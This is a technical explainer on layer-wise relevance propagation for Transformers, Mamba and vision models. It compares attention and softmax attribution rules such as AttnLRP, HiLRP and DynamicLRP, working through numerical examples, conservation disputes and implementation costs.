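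In attention, the constant-weight rule likewise gives tokens no relevance for their effect on the weights. Suppose a head completes the text "Anna has a cat. Ben has a dog. Ben's pet is a" by using "Ben's" to find the word "dog" and copying it. The rule gives relevance to "dog", whose content the head moved, but none to "Ben's" for directing the head there, although changing that word to "Anna's" would change the answer. "Ben's" can still receive relevance through residual connections and through other heads that move its content.

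Achtibat and colleagues consider this the central failing. They acknowledge that Ali and colleagues improved attributions considerably, but object that stopping the relevance at the softmax does not solve the problem of applying LRP to non-linear operations. Stopping there also makes the neurons in queries and keys impossible to explain, because their relevance is zero for every input.

The example head illustrates the effect of this omission numerically. The last column shows how much the output falls after setting one number to zero and rerunning the head.

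| Part of the head | Gradient × input | Constant-weight rule | Fall in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | −0.41 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Key 1 | −0.41 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Key 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Value 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.68 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The constant-weight rule is the only one of the three whose total matches the output, but gradient × input comes closer to the effect of deleting each part, and it correctly shows that the first key lowers the output. The deletion effects also add up to less than the output, at only 1.5, so the failure of conservation in attention does not prove that the individual scores are bad.

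In the normalisation example with entries 1 and 7, deleting the first entry would raise the score by 0.014 and deleting the second would lower it by 1.4. Holding the divisor constant gives scores of 0 and 1.4, which are close to these effects. Gradient × input gives −0.028 and 0.028, which is far off for the second entry. The case for a fixed divisor is therefore stronger than the case for fixed attention weights. This fits the tests by Ali and colleagues, in which the normalisation rule brought most of the improvement over gradient × input.

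### Why researchers still use it

The constant-weight rule conserves relevance exactly, apart from biases. It is also stable because no relevance enters the softmax, so an attention score near zero can't make the relevance explode. Its results don't depend on arbitrary choices inside a head either. Adding 1 to both keys of the example head leaves the head's output and the rule's results unchanged, but under gradient × input the keys' relevance scores go from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38. Multiplying the values by 10 and dividing the next matrix by 10 also leaves the rule's results unchanged, but changes those of the product ratio.

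Some evidence also suggests that the omission does less harm than one might expect. You et al. cite earlier work in which Transformers performed surprisingly well with hard-coded attention patterns. They also found that skipping the softmax brought relevance closer to the effect of deleting single tokens, mainly in the middle and later layers of BERT. Hard-coded patterns would hardly be enough, though, for a task like finding Ben's pet, where the tokens that matter depend on the question.

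For some purposes, a researcher wants to know about the content that heads move. Ali and colleagues used the rule to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They explained the difference between its positive and negative logits and collected the relevance of the names in the reviews. They found no consistent difference between female and male names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among the names that pushed the judgement most strongly toward positive, and "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among those that pushed it most strongly toward negative. If a name influenced the model only by redirecting attention to other words, this analysis would not have detected that influence.

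Some later methods for tracing circuits freeze the same quantities and have the same restriction. They explain how a model used the content it gathered, taking the attention weights as given. Extending the explanation to the queries and keys while keeping the total fixed is difficult. In the example head, the values already account for the full 2.5. If a conservative rule gave the query and the first key −0.5 each, in line with the effect of deleting them, it would have to give the values a total of 3.5, which is 1 more than they contribute to the output.

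## Sharing products equally and passing relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, the rule set of Achtibat and colleagues, assigns relevance to queries and keys as well as values. It splits each product's relevance equally between the two factors so that the total doesn't double, and it lets the softmax absorb relevance, as a bias does in an ordinary neuron. Only its rules for products and the softmax are new to Transformers. It still uses the ε-rule for linear layers and the identity rule for activation functions, and it still treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant.

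### Half for each factor

The derivation starts from a first-order Taylor expansion around the actual input:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,x_i + b$$

The bias term $b$ is $f$ minus the sum of the linear terms. If $f$ is a product of $N$ factors, each linear term equals $f$, so the terms add up to $Nf$ and the bias is $-(N-1)f$. For the product 0.75 × 2 in the example head, the two linear terms are 1.5 each and the bias is −1.5.

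A product of zeros is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues want a rule for products with no bias. One can drop the bias and divide each term by the sum of the terms, which gives $f/(Nf) = 1/N$. One can also spread the bias evenly, which leaves each factor with $f - \frac{N-1}{N}f = f/N$. Both routes lead to the equal-share rule:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\,R$$

Shapley values also split a product of two factors equally if an absent factor counts as zero. The first factor to join adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds the whole product. Each factor joins second in one of the two possible orders, so on average each gets half.

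An attention head sums many products, so the full rule has two steps. The linear rule divides the output among the products, and the equal-share rule then halves each product's relevance. With the earlier notation, this gives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

This formula differs from applying the linear rule twice only by the factor of 2, which removes the doubling. In the example head, it gives 0.75 and 0.5 for the attention weights and the same for the values, matching the halving of Chefer and colleagues. The same formula divides the relevance of the attention scores, with queries and keys in place of weights and values.

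The Shapley argument covers one multiplication at a time. In the earlier example of 2 × 3 × 4, each factor has a Shapley value of 8, but repeated halving gives 12, 6 and 6. You et al. measured the effect of multiplication order on two small digit classifiers with attention but no softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but one multiplied queries by keys first and the other multiplied keys by values first. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79.

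### The softmax rule

For scores $s_i$ and weights $a_i$, the derivatives of the softmax are

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} a_i(1-a_i) & i = j \\ -a_i a_j & i \neq j \end{cases}$$

Each weight $a_j$ sends score $s_i$ the message $s_i\,(\partial a_j/\partial s_i)\,R(a_j)/a_j$. Adding up the messages gives the rule:

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i\sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

The subtracted part is what weight $i$ would have received if the weights had shared their relevance in proportion to their size. In a head with a single output number $O$, the equal-share rule sets $R(a_i)$ to half of $a_i v_i\,\partial f/\partial O$, and the softmax rule becomes

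$$R(s_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_i\,s_i\,(v_i - O)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial O}$$

When a higher output raises the explained score, a positive attention score has positive relevance if the corresponding value is above average and negative relevance if it is below average.

In the example head, the weights have a total relevance of 1.25. The first score gets ln 3 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25) = −0.21, and the second gets 0 because the score itself is 0. The equal-share rule then splits the −0.21 between the query and the first key.

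| Part of the head | Relevance under AttnLRP |
|---|---|
| Query | −0.10 |
| Key 1 | −0.10 |
| Key 2 | 0 |
| Value 1 | 0.75 |
| Value 2 | 0.5 |
| All inputs | 1.04 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | 1.46 |

The minus sign is correct, because attending more to the first token would lower the output. The identity rule for the softmax gave this key positive relevance, and the constant-weight rule gave it none. AttnLRP also avoids the exploding relevance of the earlier softmax rules, because it assigns near-zero relevance to scores near zero.

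Arras, Puri and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is gradient × input. Each product that the relevance passes through halves it, so the values in the table have half of their gradient × input scores (1.5 and 1.0), and the query and first key have a quarter of theirs (−0.41).

The rule inherits a weakness from the gradient. When one weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change it, so the softmax passes on almost no relevance. Suppose the first key in the example head were ln 999, about 6.9. The weights would be 0.999 and 0.001, and the output would be about 2. Setting that key to zero would raise the output to 3, yet the first score's relevance is only −0.007. A head that puts nearly all its attention on "dog" to answer the question about Ben's pet would therefore give "Ben's" almost no relevance for directing attention there. The constant-weight rule also misses this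 influence, and capturing it is the main reason for sending relevance through the softmax.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this saturation but consider it harmless inside attention, because relevance still flows through the values. A softmax at the end of a classifier has no such second path, so they suggest dividing the scores by a larger temperature to flatten the output. They did not test this, since their explanations start from the logit.

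Large scores can cause the opposite error. If both scores in the example head were 10, the weights would be equal and the output 3, and the rule would assign the scores relevances of −2.5 and 2.5. But the output always lies between 2 and 4, so changing one score could not move it by more than 1. You et al. also identify large, similar scores as a case where the linear approximation fails, although they expect it to discriminate too little between inputs.

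They also object that a softmax over uniform scores has a non-zero default output, which LRP then spreads evenly over inputs that contributed nothing. This objection fits the method of Voita and colleagues, which spreads relevance evenly, better than it fits AttnLRP, whose softmax rule assigns no relevance to scores of zero.

### The dispute over the bias term

The inputs of the example head account for only 1.04 of an output of 2.5. Whether this violates conservation depends on whether the bias term counts as a recipient of relevance.

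Ali and colleagues hold to strict conservation. Achtibat and colleagues describe this position as the view that a linear decomposition of a non-linear function should typically have no bias term. Achtibat and colleagues agree for products and RMSNorm, which are zero when their inputs are zero. But a softmax over $N$ zeros outputs $1/N$ for each, which they argue acts like a built-in bias that no input caused. Arras, Puri and colleagues defend the softmax rule in the same way.

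The example supports this reading, since nearly all of the absorbed relevance corresponds to the head's output under equal attention to the tokens. That output would be 3, and half of it is 1.5. The softmax absorbs 1.46, and the difference of 0.04 is the error of the linear approximation.

However, once the bias counts as a recipient, any first-order expansion satisfies conservation if the bias takes the remainder. Giving each factor in 0.75 × 2 the full 1.5, which doubled the relevance, would be acceptable too, with −1.5 for the bias, and so would plain gradient × input for the whole network. The choice between the rules then depends on whether zero input gives zero output, not on how much relevance is absorbed. Achtibat and colleagues call an expansion of layer normalisation around the actual input "not meaningful" because the bias absorbs 99% of the relevance, but in the example head the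 softmax absorbs 117% of the relevance that reaches the weights (more than all of it, because the scores' total relevance is negative).

The test is somewhat arbitrary for a softmax, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. If both keys in the example head increase by 1, the head still absorbs 1.46 and the query still gets −0.10, but the keys' relevance changes from −0.10 and 0 to −0.20 and 0.09. This matters less if the shift comes from a learned bias in the key computation, because the bias absorbs the difference and the tokens' own vectors get the same relevance as before. Their relevance does change if the shift comes from something the vectors have in common.

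The absorbed relevance also affects comparisons between inputs. For a single output number, the total that leaves a head is

$$\text{total relevance of the inputs} = \tfrac{1}{2}R(O) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,v)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial O}$$

If a head's attention scores are unrelated to its values, the covariance is zero and half of the relevance disappears. If a word's content passes through the value paths of three such heads in succession, the word receives an eighth of the relevance that the constant-weight rule would send it along that route. Content that stays on the residual connections keeps its full share. AttnLRP thus discounts information that passes through many heads, and it is hard to see a reason for this in the model's computation. Normalising the final scores to a fixed total would not correct the discount, because different routes lose different amounts.

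### Is zero the right baseline?

The equal split looks less inevitable when an absent factor can have a value other than zero. If $a_0$ and $v_0$ are the baselines of an attention weight $a$ and a value $v$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - a_0)(v + v_0), \qquad \phi_v = \tfrac{1}{2}(v - v_0)(a + a_0)$$

The two shares add up to $av - a_0v_0$, and each is half the product when the baselines are zero. Alternatively, the baseline for the attention weights can be equal attention, which is 0.5 for each of two tokens, or the baseline for the values can be their average, which is 3.

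| | Both baselines zero | Weights compared with 0.5 | Values compared with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| Weight 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Value 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.38 |
| Value 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All three columns satisfy the Shapley axioms and conserve the output. The second column assigns more than the whole output to the values, and the third does the same for the weights. The Shapley derivation therefore justifies the equal split only if one already accepts zero as the baseline for both factors.

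Zero is a plausible baseline for a value vector, since a token with a zero value adds nothing to the output. It is a stranger baseline for a single attention weight, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero for finite scores, and a smaller weight on one token always means larger weights on others. Setting every weight to zero amounts to removing the head, which gives little information about where the head attends.

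The baseline of equal attention fits the softmax better. Scores of zero produce equal weights, so both steps would use the same baseline. In the second column, the weights' total relevance is −0.25, half of the drop from 3 to 2.5 that the head's actual attention causes. All of this could go to the first score, because the second is already at its baseline of zero. The query and first key would get −0.125 each and the values 1.25 and 1.5, for a total of 2.5, with nothing absorbed by the bias term. At least in this head, the large bias term arises because attention weights are measured from zero while the softmax starts from equal attention.

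With equal attention as the baseline, a token whose attention weight is zero still gets relevance for its value, and its weight gets the same amount with the opposite sign. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this would scatter small scores over many tokens that contributed nothing. The arithmetic shows that strict conservation is compatible with assigning relevance to the keys, but it doesn't show that this baseline would give better explanations of a trained model.

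### Gated layers and experts

Llama 2 and many later models multiply two computed quantities in their feed-forward blocks too. Such a gated block computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x$$

before its last matrix. AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to either side. If a gate's weighted sum is 1, SiLU turns it into 0.73, and with a signal of 3 the product is 2.19. When that is also the product's relevance, the gate and the signal get 1.10 each. The identity rule carries the gate's half through SiLU, the ε-rule takes both halves back through their matrices, and they meet again in the same token's vector. SiLU is zero at zero, so the gate absorbs nothing.

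Ali and colleagues did not cover these blocks. To compare the two methods, Achtibat and colleagues extended the constant-weight rule to them by treating the activated gate as a fixed number. The signal would then get all 2.19.

A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7b, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. The layer's output is

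$$\sum_i r_i\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x), \qquad r = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x))$$

where TopK keeps only the highest router scores. This has the same form as an attention head, with experts in place of tokens. If two chosen experts have router scores of ln 3 and 0 and outputs of 2 and 4, AttnLRP gives their outputs 0.75 and 0.5, gives the first router score −0.21 and lets the softmax absorb 1.46. The ε-rule then takes the −0.21 back to the token's vector, because a router score is an ordinary weighted sum.

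Zero is a more natural baseline here than in attention, since an expert that the router doesn't pick has a weight of exactly zero. But the rule explains only how the router weighted the experts it picked. An expert that narrowly missed selection gets no relevance, even if a slightly different input would have made the router pick it and changed the output a lot.

Achtibat and colleagues replaced the constant-weight treatment with their own rules one layer type at a time. Their benchmark results improved at each step, and the total gain was largest in Mixtral, which has all three layer types.

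### What it costs to run

An AttnLRP explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, regardless of how many tokens the text has. Methods that remove tokens one at a time need a forward pass for each token, but they use little memory, whereas a backward pass needs the stored intermediate results of every layer.

Gradient checkpointing reduces that memory. The software stores the results of only some layers and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them, which amounts to a second forward pass. In a model with 64 layers, it could store the results of every eighth layer and recompute eight layers at a time, so it would hold about 16 layers' worth of results instead of 64. In general, the memory grows with the square root of the number of layers.

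Even with checkpointing, AttnLRP can run out of memory. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte A100 graphics processors, Achtibat and colleagues could not use it to explain the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on its full context of 4,096 tokens, though they could use perturbation.

Their original code computed each rule explicitly. Arras, Puri and colleagues found a quicker way, which extends the detaching trick to the equal-share rule. They replace a product $ab$ with

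$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{detach}}$$

The value stays the same, but only half the gradient flows back. The softmax needs no change, since its rule is already gradient × input. On the first 1,000 sentences of a grammar dataset, this version ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original for BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast for Llama-3.2-1B.

For vision Transformers, the method has a more elaborate option that applies the z+ rule to the linearised softmax. If speed matters, Achtibat and colleagues advise skipping the softmax, as the constant-weight rule does, because the difference in faithfulness was minimal in standard vision models.

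Optimising relevance takes more computation than calculating it. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to make models that answer questions about images or audio rely more on those inputs. For each new token, their method adjusts the keys and values in several small steps to raise the relevance of the image or audio tokens. Relevance is already computed from gradients, so each step needs second-order derivatives. On a test with questions about whether an object is present in a photograph, the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 79.8% to 87.9%.

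### The LXT library

Achtibat and colleagues released their rules as LXT, an open-source library for PyTorch. Only its fast version is still maintained. The older, explicit version remains available for study and debugging, as LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* explains, but it will not be extended to new models.

A user first patches the model's code so that the backward pass halves gradients at products, stops them at the normalisation divisors and adjusts them at activation functions. The user then runs the model, calls the ordinary backward pass from the chosen logit and multiplies the token embeddings by their gradients to get the tokens' relevance. Multiplying activations by gradients at any other layer gives the relevance of the neurons there. The patch also works with fused attention, a faster implementation that never stores the attention weights, because it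 can halve the gradients at the queries, the keys and the head's output.

LXT's version 2.1 page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision Transformers as working. It marks Qwen 3 as experimental, with the warning "Attribution skewed toward first token". The page names no dedicated mixture-of-experts model, although the original paper tested Mixtral.

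GPT-2 needs special handling because most of its logits are negative. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, this can flip the sign of a whole heatmap, especially for short prompts. The guide suggests starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen logit and $-1/N$ at the others, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. The heatmap then explains how far the chosen logit is above the average, which doesn't change if all logits shift together. The guide says this works well but cites no benchmark. Its other option for GPT-2 is the constant-weight rule.

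Vision models need a second library, Zennit, because LXT doesn't include the γ-rule. The guide's example runs 15 combinations of γ values on one photograph, and the user then judges the heatmaps by eye. Choosing an explanation this way is risky because the clearest heatmap may not be the most faithful.

The library's BSD-3 licence would normally permit commercial use, but the project adds that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific purposes.

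Each new architecture still needs its own patch, and updates to the underlying model code can break existing ones. To avoid this, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of operations that PyTorch records during any forward pass. It moves backward through the graph from the output, and an operation normally passes on relevance only after receiving all of its own. When the algorithm has to postpone a calculation, it records the necessary steps as a "promise" and completes them later. Because the rules attach to basic operations, they don't depend on which model is being explained.

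## Giving relevance to position encodings and to newer kinds of layer

A Transformer's output depends on the order of its tokens as well as on which tokens they are. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that all earlier LRP rules for Transformers leave out token position. Their own method gives each token separate relevance for its embedding and its position.

### How a Transformer represents order

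Attention scores come from products of queries and keys, and shuffling the tokens would leave those products the same. Models therefore supply the order separately, usually in one of three ways:

- Encodings at the input: the model adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. Some models learn these vectors, while Vaswani and colleagues computed theirs from sines and cosines.
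- Rotary encodings: in every layer, the model takes the entries of each query and key in pairs and rotates them by angles proportional to the token's position. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle doesn't change their product, so the attention score depends only on how far apart the tokens are. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models work this way.
- ALiBi: each head adds a number proportional to the distance between two tokens to their attention score, normally to reduce attention to distant tokens.

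### Positions at the input

An encoding at the input is one term of a sum, so the linear rule applies. If $E_i$ is an entry of a token's embedding, $P_i$ the matching entry of the position vector and $z_i$ their sum, the position receives

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

If the token's entry is 3, the position's entry is 1 and the relevance is 4, the token gets 3 and the position gets 1. Lemma 3.1 follows. The two parts add up to the total, so a method that reports only the token's part breaks conservation. The missing part can be large. Bakish and colleagues found that positions held 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the relevance in the tiny, small and base versions of the image classifier DeiT.

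Whether this counts as a violation depends on how one treats biases. A learned position vector is a stored parameter that is the same for every text, so it acts like a bias, and Achtibat and colleagues regard relevance absorbed by a bias as preserved. A program could instead read off the relevance of the sum $z_i$, which would lose no relevance but would count the position's share as the token's.

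### Rotary encodings as an extra factor

A rotation multiplies the query or key instead of adding to it. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix as a factor of a product and apply the equal-share rule. Half of the relevance of a rotated query $\tilde q_i$ or key $\tilde k_i$ then goes to the rotation. In total, a position receives this much in each layer:

$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde k_i)$$

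AttnLRP gave the query and the first key of the example head a relevance of −0.10 each. If both vectors had been rotated first, each −0.10 would be split equally, with −0.05 going to the unrotated vector and −0.05 to its rotation.

Lemma 3.2 states that these rules conserve relevance. The proof treats the positions in each layer as a sink. The relevance that enters layer $l$ from above equals what the layer passes down plus what its positions absorb, so adding up all the layers gives

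$$\text{output score} = R_E + \sum_l R_P^{(l)}$$

where $R_E$ is the total relevance of the embeddings and $R_P^{(l)}$ that of the positions in layer $l$. The proof assumes that the underlying rules conserve relevance, which AttnLRP does only if the softmax's bias term counts as a recipient. It also requires the tokens to give up whatever the positions receive. On this point the paper is unclear, because it says that the non-positional part follows AttnLRP's rules, under which the unrotated query gets all the relevance of the rotated one. If the code does the same, the positions' half comes on top and the total is too large.

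A more basic difficulty is that the position receives half of the relevance whatever the angle, even when a rotation by zero degrees leaves the query unchanged. The split also depends on how the calculation is written. You et al. proved this kind of dependence for AttnLRP's product rule, and an extra factor adds another way for it to arise. The table divides an attention score's relevance of 1 in three ways. The score is the same in all three, because rotating the query and key separately gives the same product as rotating one of them by the difference between their angles.

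| Treatment of the rotation | Query | Key | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate rotations of query and key, each a factor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One rotation by the difference, applied to the query first | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Bakish and colleagues use the second treatment. *HiLRP* classifies rotary encodings as linear maps, which leads to the first treatment. The first has the advantage that a rotation matrix, like any other weight matrix, does not depend on the text.

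### The constructed ALiBi model

According to Lemma 3.3, existing rules give unfaithful explanations when a task depends on position. The proof uses a model with two tokens, one attention layer and ALiBi. The query, key and value matrices are all zero, so the content of the tokens has no effect and each value equals a bias $b$. The model has no softmax, and the distance term gives the second token an attention weight of 1 on the first token and 0 on itself, so its output is $1 \times b + 0 \times b = b$.

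Existing rules assign the relevance of the values to the bias, and the relevance of the attention weights to queries and keys that are zero, so both tokens receive zero relevance. Bakish and colleagues consider this unfaithful because the output depends on position.

Zero seems the right answer if the question is which words mattered, since changing the words would not alter the output. The lemma establishes that existing rules assign nothing to positions, but its example depends on leaving out the softmax. In a standard attention layer with these weights, the softmax would make the two attention weights add up to 1. Both would multiply the same value $b$, so the output would be $b$ whatever the positions.

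Their own rule for ALiBi gives shares that change when both positions shift by the same amount. It splits the relevance of each attention score between the content term and the distance term, then uses the linear rule to split the distance term's part between the two positions $i$ and $j$. For tokens at positions 5 and 3, the shares are 2.5 and −1.5. For positions 105 and 103, they are 52.5 and −51.5, although the distance is still 2. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign of the second share, without which the shares don't add up to 1.) The language models in their experiments use rotary encodings and DeiT uses learned ones, so they did not test this rule.

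### Combining token and position

The final score of a token adds up its positive relevance from both sources:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^+ + \sum_k \sum_{d} R(P_{i,k})_d^+$$

Here $k$ runs over the layers, $d$ over the entries, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer has a separate sink so that negative relevance in one layer doesn't cancel positive relevance in another. The combined score did better than AttnLRP on most perturbation tests.

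But the score no longer conserves relevance. If a token's embedding has relevances of 3 and −2 and its position has relevances of 1 in one layer and −1 in another, the true total is 1 but the score is 4. The positional part also grows with the number of layers, because a rotary encoding contributes in every layer and the embedding contributes only once. Conservation was the main theoretical argument for including positions, so this score must be justified by the tests.

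It is unclear whether users want positions credited at all. Word order affects meaning, since "Anna thanked Ben" and "Ben thanked Anna" use the same words but mean different things. But if a single score for "Ben" includes his position, users can't tell from it whether the model used the name or its place in the sentence. Rotary encodings and ALiBi depend on the distance between two tokens, which is a property of the pair rather than of either token. Positional scores are also hard to check by deletion, because a token always has some position, and moving it changes its distance from every other token.

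Some questions do require positional relevance, such as whether an image classifier relies on objects being in the centre or a language model favours the start of a prompt. For these questions, the two parts are more useful as separate scores. Bakish and colleagues expect positional relevance to make up a larger share of the total for objects with a usual setting, such as boats on water, but they don't test this.

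They show that positional heatmaps for DeiT cover whole objects, such as a snake or a shark, whereas AttnLRP picks out a few patches. They suggest that positional relevance captures structure and broader regions, but there may be a simpler explanation. At the input, the linear rule multiplies the patch's embedding and its position vector by the same factor, $R(z_i)/z_i$, which reflects the content of the picture. The position vectors are identical for every image, so the outline of the shark can only come from that factor. A shark-shaped positional map is therefore weak evidence that the model used the shark's location.

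### Merged patches and shifted windows

Vision Transformers cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. Hierarchical models such as Swin also limit attention to small windows, shift the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merge neighbouring patches from one stage to the next. Published rules for Transformers did not cover these steps. *HiLRP* sorts all operations into four types instead of deriving a rule for each model.

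| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value matrices; patch merging | γ-rule |
| Product of two computed quantities | Query times key, attention weight times value | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Window partitions, shifts, concatenation | Return relevance to where each number came from |

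A chain of operations conserves relevance if each operation does, so extending the method to a new model only requires assigning each of its operations to one of the four types.

Patch merging concatenates the vectors of a 2 × 2 block of patches, which is only reindexing, and then multiplies the result by a matrix, which is a linear map. Suppose the four patches contribute terms of 3, 1, −2 and 1 to an output of 3, which is also its relevance. The linear rule assigns each patch its own term as relevance. *HiLRP* derives the z+ rule for merging, which gives 1.8, 0.6, 0 and 0.6, but in practice uses the γ-rule with γ = 0.25, which gives about 2.65, 0.88, −1.41 and 0.88. The γ-rule keeps some negative evidence, which reduces the z+ rule's insensitivity to the class.

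A window shift only rearranges values, so ordinary gradient code already sends relevance back to the right place. Software that propagates relevance explicitly needs a step that reverses the shift. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to a weather model built on Swin, added such a step so that relevance would line up with physical locations. An error in this step would be easy to miss, because misplaced relevance still adds up to the right total.

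Normalisation can cause the opposite failure, in which the total relevance vanishes but the heatmap looks fine. *HiLRP* traces one cause to timm, a widely used vision model library that defines its own variants of normalisation layers. Modifying the standard layer doesn't change these variants. The algorithm's check for unmodified layers catches such cases.

In the next table, "Total" is the relevance at the pixels divided by the logit, so 1 would be exact conservation. "Hit rate" is the share of 100 images in which the most relevant pixel lies on the labelled object. The comparison method is AttnLRP without rules for the new layers.

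| Model | AttnLRP total | AttnLRP hit rate | HiLRP total | HiLRP hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP's heatmaps highlight the object most of the time even when their values sum to zero, so a localisation test would not reveal the fault. A high hit rate is also easy to get here, because the objects are large and usually central.

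*HiLRP* improves the totals, but at the pixels they still fall short by 23% to 87%, which the paper attributes to the γ-rule in the first patch layer and in convolutions. Patch merging itself conserves relevance to within rounding error in a high-precision test. The paper rejects AttnLRP's softmax rule because that rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance in an ablation, compared with 0.82 for constant attention weights, and concludes that the result does not decompose the logit. HiLRP's own total on EfficientViT-B1 is 0.13, so by the same standard it does not decompose the logit either.

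One model, MobileViT-v2, doesn't fit the four types. It normalises over the entire image, so every location depends on every other. Holding the image-wide mean constant made the heatmaps worse without improving conservation, and the paper leaves the problem open.

### Rules for single operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* divides models more finely. Its method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking a mean, and applies them to PyTorch's computation graph.

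That graph stores only what the gradients need. For $c = a + b$, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch keeps neither $a$ nor $b$, but the method needs their values to divide the relevance of $c$. It therefore postpones the division, stores the relevance of $c$ in a promise, and carries the promise backward along each branch until it reaches an operation whose result is stored. It reruns the steps forward from that result to recover $a$ or $b$, then divides the relevance and sends each share back along its branch. The search always ends because the graph stores the model's parameters and inputs.

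Residual connections complicate this because one branch of a promise may need a stored value from an operation that is waiting for relevance from the other branch. DynamicLRP avoids this deadlock by letting the promise fetch the value early, while relevance propagation is still deferred.

In a standard vision Transformer, 224 of 779 operations needed a promise. The method was still faster than AttnLRP's implementation on this model (9.7 iterations per second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96).

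The paper's rule for addition is questionable. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute size, so a block that lowers an entry can get positive relevance, as it can under Chefer and colleagues' rescaling. The plain linear rule would avoid this and, in its gradient form, wouldn't need the values of $a$ and $b$.

DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models, including Llama 3.2, Mamba and the speech recogniser Whisper. Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were the same variant of vector splitting, all in Mamba. The *Always Keep Your Promises* abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference gives a higher figure, 99.99%. These percentages measure only whether a rule exists for each operation. The paper requires each operation to conserve relevance but does not report how close the total relevance at the inputs comes to the output score.

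### State-space models

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. At each token $x_t$, it updates a state $h_t$ and reads an output $y_t$ from it:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The model computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so it multiplies input-dependent quantities together, as attention does. It then multiplies $y_t$ by a gate that it also computes from the current token.

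*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) holds $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ constant, as the constant-weight rule does with attention weights, but splits the relevance of the gate's product equally between its two factors. Applying gradient × input to the gate would double the relevance, for the same reason as in attention.

A small example shows the effect of the choice at the gate. Suppose the old state contributes 2 and the current token contributes 3 to a new state of 5, $C_t$ is 2, and the gate is 0.5. The output is 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5, and its relevance is also 5.

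| Treatment of the gate | Earlier tokens (through the old state) | Current token |
|---|---|---|
| Gate held constant | 2 | 3 |
| Product split equally | 1 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |

Splitting the product moves relevance from earlier tokens to the current one, because the current token determines the gate.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the options with a perturbation test, which removes inputs in order of relevance. A higher score means that removing the most relevant inputs first lowers the model's output much more than removing the least relevant ones first.

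| Treatment of the gate's product | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Doubling left uncorrected | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |

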